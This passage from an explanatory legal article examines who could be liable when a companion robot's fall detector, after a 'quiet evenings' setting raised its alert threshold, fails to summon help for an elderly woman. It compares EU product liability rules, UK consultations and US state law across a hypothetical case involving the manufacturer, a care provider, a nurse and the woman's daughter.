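Under the first presumption, a manufacturer whose robot never recorded its decisions has nothing to disclose, so it may be better off than one that kept a full log and withheld it. If there were no log, Mrs Dahl could turn to the presumption for complex products, or argue that the failure to keep one breached a safety requirement.

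Under the directive, a manufacturer also can't reduce what it owes Mrs Dahl because a third party, such as a nurse, contributed to the harm, but it can owe less if Mrs Dahl was herself at fault. For products under its control, it usually can't escape liability by showing that a later software update introduced the defect. It can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law rules out this defence.

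Each country must put the directive into national law, and by June 2026 only Hungary had done so, according to Mondaq. In December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had still not published a draft. The EU had planned a separate law on AI liability, but the Commission withdrew it in late 2025, according to Micallef Grimaud's *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026). Claims against a care provider, a nurse or a relative therefore depend on national rules about fault.

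In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission opened a consultation in October 2026 on treating software and AI as products. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the commission's final report is expected in late 2027.

American product liability is mostly state law. A claimant typically has to show a manufacturing defect, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning, and courts disagree about whether software alone is a product. To prove negligence, she has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, was careless and caused her harm. Many states limit what each defendant pays to its share of the fault, so a manufacturer in those states can pay less if the nurse is also found at fault.

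### One fall and four defendants

Suppose Mrs Dahl lives in an EU country in 2029. Her home care service has given her a new model of companion robot with a fall detector, which is a high-risk medical device. The robot normally rings her daughter when it estimates at least a 50 per cent chance of a fall. Two weeks ago, her daughter switched on a setting called "quiet evenings" because the robot kept reacting to slamming doors. The app's description of the setting, "fewer interruptions", left out that it also raises the threshold for a call to 70 per cent.

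At 21:12 Mrs Dahl falls in the hall and hits her head. The detector estimates a 62 per cent chance of a fall, so it rings nobody and sends the service a low-priority alarm. The nurse has 59 alarms to clear in two hours. She sees that Mrs Dahl collected her evening sachet and closes the alarm after eight seconds. A practical nurse finds Mrs Dahl at 08:10, almost 11 hours after the fall. Because of her blood thinner, she has bled heavily inside her skull, and she will need care for the rest of her life.

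The robot didn't make her fall, so her claim is for the extra harm caused by the delay. To prove that harm against any of the four defendants, she needs hospital scans and a doctor's opinion on what she would have avoided if she had been treated that night.

| Defendant | What Mrs Dahl would need to show | Record most likely to decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The setting made the detector less safe than people could expect, and a normal setting would have brought help sooner | The 62 per cent estimate, the threshold in force, the software version and the wording in the app |
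| Care provider | It organised the alarms carelessly, or it answers for the nurse's mistake as her employer | The staff rota, the alarm list for that evening, training records and the rule on when to ring |
| Nurse | A reasonably careful nurse in her position would have rung | The screen as she saw it, the eight seconds and the other alarms waiting |
| Daughter | She owed a duty of care over the setting, and a sensible person would have seen the danger | The entry for the change, the text she saw and whether her mother had agreed to it |

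The claim against the manufacturer looks strongest. A setting that makes emergency calls less likely should come with a warning, and a fall detector exists to prevent harm. The manufacturer would probably reply that the detector did send an alarm and that its instructions told nurses to check every one. Mrs Dahl's lawyer could answer that the manufacturer could have foreseen that hurried nurses would skim low-priority alarms. The manufacturer's best defence may be that a call would not have prevented the harm. If the daughter's phone was off all night, a call at 21:12 would have reached nobody unless the robot then tried someone else.

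The care provider is also in a weak position, because it gave the nurse only about two minutes for each alarm. If it had no rule requiring a phone call after a possible fall, a court could find that it had not properly supported or instructed her. A breach of Article 26 would help to show this, although national law decides whether the breach leads to compensation. In some countries, including Sweden and Finland, patient insurance pays for many avoidable healthcare injuries without proof that a particular nurse was careless.

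The eight seconds count much less against the nurse if her screen showed "low priority" in grey and three patients with chest pain were waiting. The service should therefore save what the screen displayed as well as what she pressed. She would be much more to blame if she had had only four alarms that evening and a rule on the wall told her to ring after every possible fall. Her employer would usually still pay the compensation, but she could lose her licence.

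The daughter probably did nothing wrong, unless she ignored a clear warning that choosing "fewer interruptions" would make the fall detector less sensitive. The greater risk, as Elish's warning about legal rights suggests, is that she blames herself and never contacts a lawyer. If Mrs Dahl can no longer manage her own affairs, her daughter may have to start the claim.

Suppose a court values the extra harm at €300,000 and finds that the robot was defective and contributed to all of it. Under the directive, Mrs Dahl can claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which can then try to recover part of it from the service under national law. In an American state that limits each defendant to its own share, a jury might put 40 per cent of the fault on the manufacturer. The manufacturer would then pay the equivalent of €120,000, and Mrs Dahl would have to collect the rest from the others. Naming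 a nurse therefore protects a manufacturer less under the EU rules, as long as the patient can establish a defect. If she can't, the manufacturer owes nothing under the directive, and the case focuses on the nurse's eight-second check.

### A robot with no care provider

Now suppose the daughter bought the same robot online and no home care service was involved. The Act's definition of a deployer, as quoted by the German technology association VDE, leaves out anyone using AI in "a personal non-professional activity". Neither Mrs Dahl nor her daughter would be a deployer, so nobody would have a duty under Article 26 to assign a trained person, monitor the robot or report the fall to the manufacturer.

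The manufacturer would still have to comply with Article 14, but the article lists what the system must let assigned overseers do, and nobody has assigned an overseer in this household. The low-priority alarm that went to the nurse would instead go to no one, or to the daughter's phone, perhaps while she was asleep.

Mrs Dahl could still claim under the European Union's product liability rules. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If she can't identify anyone responsible in the EU, she can ask the seller to name someone, and the seller becomes liable if it doesn't do so within a month. The same can apply to some online marketplaces. But if the robot wasn't defective, she would have no employer or service to claim from, only her daughter. If Mrs Dahl had switched on "quiet evenings" herself after a clear warning,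 her own fault could reduce her claim against the manufacturer.

The seller could partly address this problem by asking the buyer, before delivery, who will respond to alarms at night. If the buyer has no one, the seller could offer a staffed response service or state on the box that the robot may detect a fall without anyone coming to help.
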